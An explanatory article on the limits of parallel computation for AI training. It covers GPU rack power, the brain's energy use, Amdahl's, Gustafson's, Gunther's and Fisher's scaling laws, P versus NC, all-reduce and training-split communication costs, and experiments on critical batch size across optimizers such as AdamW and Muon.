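Delivering the power is difficult too. The chip runs at about 1 volt, so at 2,300 watts it draws around 2,300 amperes. Losses in a conductor grow with the square of the current, so the rack distributes power at 50 volts and lowers the voltage close to the chip. SemiAnalysis calculates that using 50 volts instead of 12 reduces these losses by a factor of 17 for a board that draws 4,800 watts.

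NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, which allows 2,500 watts per GPU, including networks and cooling. But a 190-kilowatt rack alone uses about 2,600 watts per GPU. The site could not run all its racks at that power, so its actual computing rate would probably be lower than the combined peak rate of its chips.

### The brain as a measured example

The human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* puts its power at 12 watts, and the more common estimate is 20 watts, so the brain uses about 9 to 15 watts per litre. A Vera Rubin rack that takes up 1.5 cubic metres and draws 230 kilowatts uses about 150 watts per litre, at least ten times as much.

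Scientists usually infer the brain's energy use from its glucose consumption, which they measure with PET scans, and from its blood flow, which they measure with fMRI. Neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's group reviewed such studies and found that a brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Most of the brain's energy therefore goes to activity and upkeep that continue whatever the person is doing.

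Communication seems to take much more of the brain's energy than computation does. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses 0.1 watts, while sending signals over long distances uses 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. Both figures measure energy supplied by ATP, the molecule that powers cells. The rest of the brain's 20 watts includes energy used by other regions and for cell maintenance, as well as heat lost in converting glucose to ATP.

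The factor of 35 depends on how the researchers divided the brain's activity into computation and communication, and they note that earlier studies divided it differently. It also can't be compared directly with the 17.9% that Liu and colleagues found for data movement in the B200, a figure that excludes the wires inside the cores. According to the same study of the cortex, a neuron's computation is about 10^8 times less efficient than the physical ideal.

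Nobody knows how many operations per second the brain performs, because it has no standard unit of computation. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* describes converting its activity into FLOP/s as "at least not trivial" and possibly a mismeasurement. The result depends mostly on what counts as an operation. Suppose the cortex has 2 × 10^10 neurons, each of which fires once per second, and that each firing takes about 2,500 signals across synapses, the connections between neurons. The number of operations per second could then be any of the following:

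| What counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| One operation per synaptic signal | 5 × 10^13 |
| 100 FLOPs to model each signal's effect over time | 5 × 10^15 |
| A detailed simulation, with 1,000 sections per neuron, 10,000 updates per second and 100 FLOPs per update | 2 × 10^19 |

The highest of these three figures for the same cortex is 400,000 times the lowest. Different assumptions about firing rates would widen the range further. A program that matched the brain's abilities without copying its mechanism might need fewer operations than even the lowest figure, because much of what a neuron does may not affect the outcome.

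Because of this uncertainty, we can't tell whether the brain is more efficient per operation than a chip. Dividing the figures in the table by 20 watts gives between 2.5 × 10^12 and 10^18 operations per joule for the brain. Rubin's peak is 1.5 × 10^13 at 4-bit precision, so the brain could be anywhere from six times less efficient to about 66,000 times more efficient. The brain's volume and power are much better known, and they show that human-level intelligence is physically possible in about 1.3 litres on no more than about 20 watts.

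## The theory of dividing a computation among processors

Now that clock speeds have stopped rising, computers get faster mainly by dividing work among more processors. The speed-up is the time one processor takes divided by the time the group takes. N processors can give a speed-up of at most N. Markov explains that one processor could simulate N processors by doing part of each one's work in turn, which would take about N times as long. If the group were more than N times as fast as the best serial program, the simulation would also be faster than that program, which is a contradiction. Measured speed-ups occasionally exceed N slightly because extra processors bring extra fast memory.

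### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program does little for the rest. Suppose a task takes one processor one unit of time, and a share s of that time goes on serial work. If N processors divide the remainder evenly, the task takes s + (1 − s)/N, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. With 5% serial work, it can never exceed 20:

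| Processors | Speed-up | Speed-up per processor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 19 | 10.0 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.02 |
| No limit | 20 | – |

If 5% of a computation must run serially, the maximum speed-up is 20, and 19 processors give half of that. Going from 100 processors to 1,000 shortens the task by only 14%. Halving the serial share to 2.5% would raise the maximum to 40, so programmers often gain more from finding a less serial method than from buying processors.

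The formula is optimistic because it leaves out the time that processors spend communicating or waiting for one another.

### Gustafson's reply

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger task. Suppose a machine with N processors runs for an hour, of which 3 minutes are serial and 57 are parallel. One processor would need 3 + 57N minutes for the same work. If s is now the serial share of the parallel machine's time,

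speed-up = s + (1 − s)N.

With s at 5%, 100 processors give a speed-up of 95 and 1,000 give 950.

The two laws are consistent, because they measure the serial share differently. The task that keeps 100 processors busy for an hour would take one processor 5,703 minutes, and the 3 serial minutes are 0.05% of that. Putting 0.05% into Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of about 95.

Amdahl's law applies when the task is fixed and the goal is to finish it sooner. Gustafson's law applies when the time is fixed, more work is worth doing, and the serial part does not grow with the task. Markov's example is web search, where a larger machine can search more data in the same time. Gustafson's law also applies when a chatbot company adds GPUs to serve more users, but Amdahl's applies if the company wants to answer one user sooner. Training falls between the two because a larger cluster can process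 more text in each gradient step, but beyond the critical batch size this hardly reduces the number of steps.

### Gunther's scalability law

Under both laws, an extra processor never does any harm. In practice it can, as when so many people join a project that they spend their days in meetings. In 1993 the performance analyst Neil Gunther proposed a formula that allows for this:

speed-up = N ÷ (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)).

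The σ term covers work for which processors must queue. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with σ as the serial fraction. The κ term covers the time processors spend keeping their information consistent. If each processor must check with all the others, this adds κ(N − 1) to the running time, so checking takes longer with each processor added. The speed-up peaks at N = √((1 − σ)/κ) and then falls.

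If σ is 5% and κ is 0.01%, the speed-up peaks at 14.4 with about 97 processors. With 1,000 processors it is 6.6, slightly lower than with 10.

Engineers find σ and κ by timing a program on machines of several sizes and fitting the formula to the results. The speed-up can peak at a very different number of processors if the program coordinates them differently. If the processors in this example combined their information in a tree, and each level took 0.01% of the single-processor time, the speed-up would peak at just over 19, with around 6,600 processors.

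### Fisher's limit

All three formulas require the serial share as an input. Fisher's 1988 result uses only the facts that processors take up space and that signals travel at a finite speed.

Suppose processors of a fixed size fill a grid in d dimensions, and the answer must appear at one of them after time t. A processor too far away for its signals to arrive by then cannot affect the answer. The number within range is at most about t^d, since the area of a disc grows as t² and the volume of a ball as t³. Each of these processors can do at most about t operations. If the task takes T operations, then

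T ≤ t^d × t = t^(d+1), and so t ≥ T^(1/(d+1)).

T can be the number of steps in the best serial method, because one processor could simulate any parallel method that used fewer steps in total. The minimum time therefore grows as the cube root of T on a flat chip and as the fourth root in a solid block.

This conflicts with Gustafson's law for very large machines. If the answer depends on all the work, a task 10,000 times as large must eventually take at least ten times as long, even in three dimensions and with any number of processors. A batch of unrelated web searches is not subject to this limit because no single answer depends on them all.

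Markov used the result to estimate how much chip designers could gain by stacking circuits. A task that takes at least t steps on a flat chip would take at least t^(3/4) steps in a solid block, which Markov calls "a significant but not dramatic speedup". Even this speedup requires the number of layers to keep growing, because a chip with two or three layers scales like a flat one.

Fisher's argument, as Markov reports it, leaves out heat. The following extension is an original, unpublished rough calculation. An irreversible machine can sustain operations only at a rate proportional to its surface area. The surface of the region within signalling range grows as t², so in time t the machine can do at most about t² × t = t³ operations. The minimum time in three dimensions then rises from T^(1/4) to T^(1/3), the same as on a flat chip. Letting the machine warm up during the task does not help,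 because the heat it can store grows with its volume, which also grows as t³. For a reversible machine, whose rate grows as the radius to the power 5/2, the minimum is T^(2/7), provided its parts rarely need to exchange results.

| Machine | Minimum time | Steps for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | T | 10^24 |
| Flat | T^(1/3) | 10^8 |
| Solid, ignoring heat | T^(1/4) | 10^6 |
| Solid, reversible | T^(2/7) | 7 × 10^6 |
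| Solid, irreversible | T^(1/3) | 10^8 |

These figures leave out constant factors, which can be enormous. If each step took one cycle of an H100's clock, 10^8 steps would take 55 milliseconds, but ten thousand H100s running at 25% of their peak would need nearly five days to do 10^24 FLOPs. The derivation proves that returns must diminish beyond some size and gives the rate at which they do, but finding that size for a given machine requires measuring its processors and links.

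### Are some problems inherently serial?

A task might also be hard to divide because every possible method of solving it involves a long chain of steps. Computer scientists study this possibility by classifying problems by how their difficulty grows with n, the size of the input.

The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The class NC, named after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger, contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, with a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) gives the example of multiplying n numbers, which processors can do in about log₂ n steps by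 repeatedly multiplying in pairs, as in the tree-shaped circuit described earlier.

Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can simulate the others. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. According to Markov, the conjecture that the classes differ is an attempt to explain why many problems with efficient serial methods have no efficient parallel ones.

The most likely exceptions are the P-complete problems. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) defines a problem in P as P-complete if a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel solution to any P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given network of AND, OR and NOT gates on given inputs. The obvious method works through the gates in order, since each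 needs the outputs of earlier ones.

Another example is maximum flow, the problem of moving as much as possible through a network of pipes, when the pipes' capacities can be very large numbers. *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Maximum Flow Revisited* (2026) notes that no known parallel method solves circuit value problems in a number of steps that grows as n to a power below one.

### A serial-looking problem that turned out to be parallel

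A problem can look serial only because of the method used to solve it, as with the Fibonacci series. In the bipartite perfect matching problem, each of n workers can do some of n jobs, and the goal is to determine whether every worker can have a different job. Methods known since the 1960s build an assignment one worker at a time, and each change depends on all the earlier ones.

A later method avoids this chain by using random numbers. The computer makes a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job. It enters a random number where the worker can do the job and zero elsewhere, then calculates the table's determinant, a single number that parallel machines can compute quickly. A full assignment exists if the determinant is not zero, and probably doesn't if it is zero, though the terms may have cancelled by chance.

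About a decade ago, researchers removed the randomness, but their method needed around n^(log n) processors, or around 10^30 for 1,024 workers. In *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues replaced the random numbers with fixed blocks of numbers taken from error-correcting codes. This cut the number of processors to a fixed power of n, which puts the problem in NC. Their result covers only matching between two separate groups, such as workers and jobs.

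The discovery may not affect real machines. When a reader asked whether it was relevant to GPUs, the complexity theorist Eric Allender replied that it probably was not, but that it was still important for understanding which problems are hard.

### The status of P versus NC in December 2026

P versus NC was still open in early December 2026, and the AI-generated proofs of that autumn did not settle it. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional classes, a term that covers P, NP and NC. On 3 December, he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P versus NP was also unsolved and that there were no good approaches to it. P versus NP asks whether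 problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself show that P ≠ NC.

The answer is known for VP, the class of calculations that use only addition and multiplication and produce polynomials of moderate degree. Fortnow notes that any such calculation can be rearranged so that its longest chain of steps grows only as (log n)². The limit on degree excludes calculations such as squaring a number n times in a row, which gives a polynomial of degree 2^n.

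Even a proof that P ≠ NC would provide little information about how fast a particular AI system could run. It would not rule out large but limited speed-ups on P-complete problems. Nor would it show that training a neural network requires a long chain of gradient steps, since another training method might need fewer.

A problem in NC may also be slow to solve in parallel. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) compares chains of log n and (log n)² steps for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the lengths that language models now process. The shorter chains have 16 to 20 steps and the longer ones 256 to 400, although both are polylogarithmic.

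The theory also leaves out distance. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) describes the usual model, an imaginary machine in which any processor can read any memory cell in one step. In a real machine, the cells of a larger memory are farther from the processor on average. Markov points out that matrix multiplication takes about log n steps in the imaginary machine, but that Fisher's limit makes this impossible in physical space.

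### How long a series of messages takes

The formula for a single transfer, latency plus size divided by bandwidth, extends to a series. If k messages must follow one another,

total time = k × latency + total data ÷ bandwidth.

A programmer can therefore save time by sending less data or by sending it in fewer rounds. On the earlier example link, with a latency of 5 microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second, latency takes up more than half the communication time if the messages average less than 250 kilobytes.

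### All-reduce

The most important exchange in AI training is the all-reduce. Each of N GPUs starts with its own list of numbers, such as the gradients from its part of the batch, and each must end up with the sum of all the lists.

The simplest method is for one GPU to collect every list, add them up and send out the result. With 1,024 GPUs, it would have to receive 1,023 full lists while the others waited. Amer, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models*, describe a more balanced method. Suppose four GPUs stand in a ring and each divides its list into quarters:

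1. Each GPU passes one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. After three rounds, each GPU holds the finished total for a different quarter.
2. The finished quarters travel round the ring for another three rounds, until every GPU has all four.

Each GPU receives six quarters of a list, or one and a half lists. With N GPUs, each receives 2(N − 1)/N lists, which approaches two as N grows.

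No method can do better if the GPUs do all the adding themselves and each message carries one partial sum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prove this by counting the messages needed for a single number, or word. At least N − 1 messages must arrive before any GPU can have information from all N. When message N − 1 arrives, at most one GPU can have the full sum, so each of the other N − 1 must receive at least one more message. The total is therefore at least 2(N − 1) messages, or 2(N − 1)/N per GPU on average. Network switches that add numbers in transit can roughly halve the amount each GPU receives.

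The ring moves as little data as possible but takes 2(N − 1) rounds. Another method, recursive halving and doubling, moves the same amount in 2 log₂ N rounds. In each round, the GPUs exchange data in pairs, first in ever smaller pieces and then in ever larger ones. The table gives the time to sum a gradient of 256 megabytes over the link described above, assuming that every pair of GPUs can communicate at full speed:

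| GPUs | Ring | Halving and doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.0 ms | 9.0 ms |
| 1,024 | 20.5 ms | 10.3 ms |
| 131,072 | 1.3 s | 10.4 ms |

With the better method, the all-reduce time hardly grows as GPUs are added, while each GPU's share of the arithmetic shrinks. Suppose the arithmetic for one gradient step would take a single GPU 10 seconds. With 1,024 GPUs, the arithmetic takes 9.8 milliseconds and the all-reduce takes 10.3, so the speed-up is about 500. The speed-up stays below 977 for any number of GPUs, because the all-reduce limits it in the same way as the serial share in Amdahl's law.

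GPUs can start sending some gradients while still calculating others. In this example, perfect overlap would raise the speed-up with 1,024 GPUs to nearly 970, and adding more GPUs would barely increase it.

### Four ways to split a training run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph distinguish four ways to divide a training run. They argue that the list is complete for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work, because developers can only split a single multiplication or give different multiplications to different GPUs.

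**Data parallelism** gives each GPU a copy of the model and a share of the batch. The GPUs work separately until the end of the step, when they combine their gradients in an all-reduce. Amer and colleagues point out that this raises throughput but does not speed up any single pass through the model, because each GPU still runs every layer in turn.

**Tensor parallelism** divides the matrices within each layer. Several GPUs work on the same tokens at once, which can shorten the time per layer. But each GPU computes only part of each sum it needs, so the GPUs have to combine their results with an all-reduce within every layer before continuing.

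**Pipeline parallelism** gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. The only data that must move is each stage's output, which goes to the next stage, and the corresponding gradients, which come back. The difficulty is idle time. If a whole batch goes through eight stages in one piece, only one stage is ever working and the GPUs are idle 87.5% of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into m microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With S stages, the idle share is

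(S − 1) ÷ (S − 1 + m).

With eight stages, each GPU is idle 47% of the time with 8 microbatches and 10% with 64. But smaller microbatches have lower arithmetic intensity, because each GPU must reread its parameters from memory for every one. A more recent schedule removes the idle time altogether by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for. For S stages, it needs at least 2S − 1 microbatches and about twice the memory.

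**Expert parallelism** applies only to models whose layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small part of the model chooses an expert for each token, and the GPUs send the token's data to wherever that expert is stored. The same message can carry the data to the next pipeline stage, so combining expert and pipeline parallelism adds little traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the experts get equal numbers of tokens. Otherwise, the GPUs holding experts with fewer tokens would have to wait.

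The table gives the total number of words the GPUs receive per gradient step when a single method divides the work N ways. Here p is the number of parameters, b is the number of tokens in the batch and L is the number of layers. The model represents each token with w numbers between layers and h numbers within a layer.

| Method | Divides | Words received per gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | 2p(N − 1) |
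| Tensor | The matrices in each layer | about 8bL√(whN) for large N |
| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | 2bw(N − 1) |
| Expert | The experts in each layer | 2bw(L − 1)(N − 1)/N |

### Why mixing the methods costs least

A matrix multiplication is like a three-dimensional block whose volume represents the arithmetic. If the block is divided among GPUs, the faces of each piece represent the data that its GPU uses or produces. Cutting a cube into 1,000 thin slices creates far more surface than cutting it into 1,000 small cubes. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the slices require 37 times as much communication between GPUs.

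The same reasoning applies to the whole training run. For a model without experts, the traffic from data and pipeline parallelism grows in proportion to the number of ways each divides the work, and the traffic from tensor parallelism grows as the square root of the number of ways it does. The product of these three numbers is the number of GPUs. Total traffic is lowest when increasing any of the three by 1% would add the same amount of traffic. On a large enough cluster of N GPUs, the data and pipeline splits should therefore each grow as N^(1/4), and the tensor split as N^(1/2).

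Total traffic then grows only as N^(1/4), compared with N for data parallelism alone. The total arithmetic in the step stays the same, so the ratio of communication to arithmetic also grows as N^(1/4). Using 10,000 times as many GPUs for the same step makes this ratio ten times as high.

For a worked example, take a model with 100 layers, w = 10,000 and h = 40,000, which gives 80 billion parameters. It trains on batches of 4 million tokens, using 10,000 GPUs:

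| Split | Words received per gradient step |
|---|---|
| Tensor only, 10,000 ways | 6.4 × 10^15 |
| Data only, 10,000 ways | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| 100 copies of the model, each with 100 pipeline stages | 2.4 × 10^13 |

The mixed split needs 67 times less traffic than data parallelism alone. Tensor parallelism requires so much traffic here that the mix with the least traffic would not use it until the cluster was several times larger.

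The split with the least network traffic is not necessarily the fastest. Each copy of this model gets 40,000 tokens per step, which must be divided into at least 199 microbatches of about 200 tokens to keep 100 stages busy. At 8-bit precision, multiplying a microbatch by one of the model's matrices takes about 196 multiply-adds per byte moved, but an H100 needs 299 to reach its peak rate. Memory bandwidth would therefore limit the GPUs to about two thirds of their peak.

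Developers could use fewer stages and larger microbatches if they split each layer among several GPUs, but the GPUs would then have to exchange far more data, so this works best within a group connected by especially fast links. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the clusters that trained GPT-4 had only eight GPUs in each such group, so splitting a layer among more than eight would have required the slower network between groups. The best mix of methods for a given cluster therefore depends on the measured speed of its links as well as on these formulas.

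## Training experiments on how much work can be done in parallel

The formulas for splitting up a training run show how quickly a cluster can finish one gradient step. The total training time also depends on how many of these serial steps the model needs. Developers can reduce the number of steps by using larger batches, which also let more GPUs work in parallel. Experiments test how far this works for a given network. Most of them count steps instead of hours, so they measure the limits of the training method rather than those of a particular cluster.

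### What a larger batch does

The loss is a model's average prediction error over all the text it might see. Each batch contains only a sample of that text, so the gradient varies somewhat from batch to batch, and this variation is called gradient noise. With a small batch, most of each step is noise, which averages out over many steps. A developer could get much the same result by processing the passages from those steps all at once and taking one longer step, which replaces serial steps with parallel work.

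Once a batch is large enough to give nearly the true gradient, adding more text hardly changes the step. Even an exact gradient describes the slope only at the current parameter values, so a very long step would overshoot. The computer has to take a limited step and then recalculate the gradient.

### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this reasoning into a formula. The derivation is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter. Let G be the true gradient, H the curvature of the loss (how fast the gradient changes as the parameter moves) and σ² the variance of the gradient between single examples. Averaging over a batch of b examples cuts the variance to σ²/b. If the parameter moves by ε times the estimated gradient, the loss falls on average by

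εG² − ½ε²H(G² + σ²/b).

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. With the best choice of ε, the improvement is

ΔL = ΔLmax ÷ (1 + b_noise/b).

Here ΔLmax = G²/2H is the improvement from a step with an exact gradient, and b_noise = σ²/G² is the noise scale. For a model with many parameters, the noise scale is roughly the total variance of the gradient's components divided by the gradient's squared length.

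A batch one-tenth the size of the noise scale gives 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, of the maximum progress per step. A batch equal to the noise scale gives 50%, and a batch ten times as large gives 91%.

Averaging over a whole run gives the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss:

steps = minimum steps + (minimum data ÷ b).

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the minimum number of steps as the serial part. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the minimum data divided by the minimum steps, and expected it to be close to the average noise scale. Suppose a model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, so that its critical batch size is 1 million tokens:

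| Batch, in tokens | Progress per step, compared with the maximum | Steps | Total tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9% | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 50% | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 91% | 11,000 | 110 billion |
| 100 million | 99% | 10,100 | 1,010 billion |

If each GPU handles the same amount of text per step, the first tenfold increase in GPUs cuts the number of steps by 82%. The second cuts it by 45%, and the third by only 8%.

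McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions". For example, it covers only the next step and assumes that every step has the best possible length. They therefore tested it on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and video games. For most tasks, they trained networks at many batch sizes, retuning the step length for each. The trade-off between steps and data usually fitted the formula well, and the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten.

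The critical batch sizes ranged from 20 images for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers to more than 10 million observations for a system that played the team game Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound because the researchers could not afford a full set of runs. The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during a run, because a model's gradient shrinks as it improves while the noise stays about the same. Developers can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later.

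### Longer training allows larger batches

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured the critical batch size of language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They simulated large batches by adding up gradients from smaller ones and counted the steps each model needed to reach a target loss. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which training takes 20% more steps than it would if doubling the batch size always halved the number of steps. By the formula above, this is about a fifth of the noise scale, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 2018 ones.

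When Zhang and colleagues increased data in proportion to model size, the critical batch size grew as roughly the 0.47 power of model size. By that fit, a model eight times as large could use batches 2.7 times as large. When they kept the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, an eightfold larger model could use batches only about 20% larger. Training a 302-million-parameter model for longer, by contrast, raised its critical batch size about as much as scaling up both model and data. The amount of data therefore mattered much more than the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) restates the law in tokens:

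critical batch size ≈ 22.9 × (training tokens)^0.47.

The number of steps at this batch size grows as the 0.53 power of the data. With 100 times as much data, the batch can be about 9 times as large, so more GPUs can work at once, but training also takes about 11 times as many steps, which must run one after another. The formula gives 100,000 steps with batches of 10 million tokens for a trillion tokens of data. That is about 40 times as much data as in Zhang and colleagues' largest setting, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing.

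### A law with separate terms for steps and batch size

The 2018 formula implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data. In practice, the standard optimizer AdamW works best with batches well above that size. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposed a law in July 2026 that allows for this:

loss = E + A/p^α + B/b^β + C/s^γ,

where p is the number of parameters, b is the batch size in tokens, s is the number of steps, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. Making the batch larger shrinks only the third term. If a run has too few steps, the fourth term stays large no matter how many GPUs share the batch.

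Schaipp fitted the law to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and steps from an earlier set of AdamW runs. For a fixed amount of data, the batch size with the lowest loss was

0.667 × (training tokens)^0.566.

For a trillion tokens, this gives batches of about 4.1 million tokens and 240,000 steps. The best batch size is smaller than the critical one here because it minimises loss for the given data, while the critical batch size allows some waste to reduce the number of steps. Schaipp estimates that batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range waste at most 5% of the computation. A developer could therefore use about twice the best batch size, and half as many steps, with little waste.

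The law has weaknesses. The fitted value of E is close to zero, which would mean a good enough model could predict text perfectly, but language is partly unpredictable. Some constants changed considerably when Schaipp fitted the law to a second set of runs. An older law from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Schaipp lists for comparison, gives a best batch size of about 15 million tokens for the same trillion-token run, nearly four times the size this law gives.

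### Does Muon work with larger batches than AdamW?

Critical batch size depends on the optimizer as well as the data. AdamW scales each parameter's update according to the recent size of that parameter's own gradient. Muon, an optimizer published in 2024, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjusts the whole update to have roughly equal strength in every independent direction.

*Muon* (Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) compares the Muon and AdamW optimizers on models of 17.5 to 203 million parameters, with batches of 128,000 to 8 million tokens. Muon needed fewer tokens than AdamW, and its relative advantage did not shrink as batches grew. Mehta and colleagues report that Essential AI had found the same pattern earlier in 2025 on models of up to 4 billion parameters, with token savings of 10% to 15%. Mehta and colleagues found savings of around 50% and do not explain the difference.

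Larger batches still gave diminishing returns with Muon. A model with 54 million parameters reached its target in 35,000 steps with batches of 0.5 million tokens, 18,000 with 2 million and 12,000 with 8 million. The last fourfold increase in batch size cut the steps by only a third and raised the total data from 36 to 96 billion tokens. The 2018 formula, fitted to the first two results, predicts about 13,700 steps for the third, fairly close to the measured 12,000.

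Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, found a less lasting advantage for Muon. It generally needed fewer steps than AdamW to train a 320-million-parameter language model, but its lead narrowed at the largest batches. Muon's settings also mattered. On one image-recognition task, with the same network and images, changing how Muon averaged past gradients and how strongly it pulled parameters towards zero raised the batch size that needed the least computation from about 128 images to at least 4,096.

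The largest tests came from NVIDIA in July 2026. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for any one token. One of their models had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table gives its scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), programming and mathematics, with step counts calculated from the final batch size:

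| Optimizer | Batch, in tokens | Steps, approximately | MMLU | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 25 million | 120,000 | 73.4 | 62.2 | 79.7 |
| Muon | 25 million | 120,000 | 73.7 | 62.2 | 82.5 |
| Muon | 50 million | 60,000 | 74.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 |
| Muon | 75 million | 40,000 | 74.0 | 61.9 | 81.5 |

With Muon, tripling the batch cut the number of steps by about two thirds with little change in the scores. Zhang and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of about 17 million tokens for this much data, far below 75 million, but it came from AdamW-type training of models without experts. In Khona and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model, each token goes to only 6 of 512 experts, so an expert receives about 1% of the batch on average. A batch that is very large for the model's shared parts may therefore still be modest for each expert.

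Khona and colleagues report that AdamW became unstable and less efficient as they enlarged its batches. They give benchmark scores for AdamW only at 25 million tokens, so the scores do not show how much worse it became. Unlike the baseline runs, the runs with larger batches began with small batches and increased them gradually. In another test, Muon and another optimizer, SOAP, remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

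The main runs used roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOPs each. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 25% of its peak rate could do that much arithmetic in about 34 minutes. The other experiments were much smaller. They show how diminishing returns set in for models of the sizes they tested, but applying their critical batch sizes to the largest training runs requires a long extrapolation.

### The best optimizer depends on batch size

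An optimizer that does well with one batch size may do worse with another. In October 2026, Dang, Wen and Malladi tested this in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, using five optimizers on a small language model. Every run used about 1.7 billion tokens, and the researchers retuned each optimizer at each batch size. Going from the smallest batches to the largest cut the number of steps from about 13,000 to about 800.

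SOAP gave the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but with 2 million it fell to third, behind Shampoo and Muon. Shampoo, an older optimizer on which SOAP is based, also tracks how the gradients in a matrix vary together. The gaps were small. With the smaller batches, SOAP led by at most 0.012 nats (the usual unit for a language model's loss), and with 2 million tokens it trailed Shampoo by 0.021.

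Dang and colleagues also looked for a rule that would adjust Muon's settings automatically when the batch size changed. They tried 216 rules for the language model and 648 for an image classifier. The best rule differed between the two tasks, and for the language model it also differed between batch sizes. The NVIDIA tests used such rules to set how far each step moves the parameters, so some of AdamW's apparent disadvantage could come from settings that suited it less well.

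A further experiment helps explain why larger batches hurt. Partway through training, Dang and colleagues switched from batches of 128,000 tokens to the equivalent of 2 million, which raised the loss compared with continuing as before. They then kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, where the loss curved most sharply. For most of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss over the next 8% of the run, while choosing 768 directions at random removed at most 3%. Much of the harm therefore came from a few directions in which frequent small corrections matter. The experiment saved no serial steps, because those directions still needed an update for every small batch, but it suggests that an optimizer that handled them better might allow larger batches.

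### Trading GPUs for time

All these experiments assume that new text is plentiful. If developers run short and train on the same text repeatedly, large batches have another disadvantage. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, October 2026) studied this case using models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters and 0.33 billion to 3 billion tokens of text.

With 1 billion tokens of text, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with batches of about 260,000 tokens and 20 passes through the data. Its loss on new text was 2.977, compared with 3.124 for batches eight times as large. Smaller batches also did worse. Min's likely explanation for the advantage over larger batches is that gradient noise, which is greater in smaller batches, makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Large batches allow more work in parallel, but several attempts to give them this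 benefit, including adding artificial noise, brought no clear or consistent improvement. However, changes to the training method, such as rearranging the documents before each pass, doubled the best batch size for the two smaller models.

Min then treated GPUs and time as separate budgets, counting time in gradient steps. With a deadline of 8,000 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss using large batches on 64 GPUs. With 32,000 steps, smaller batches on 16 GPUs did better, and using more GPUs to enlarge the batch would have made the result worse. Min measured these losses, but because time was counted in steps, they do not show how many hours a real cluster would save.

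Min extended the fitted curves to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of text, and projected that getting close to the lowest possible loss would take about 214 passes over the text and 340 million gradient steps. At an estimated 2.1 seconds per step, that comes to 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. Min calls this example illustrative because it goes far beyond the models and data in the experiments.

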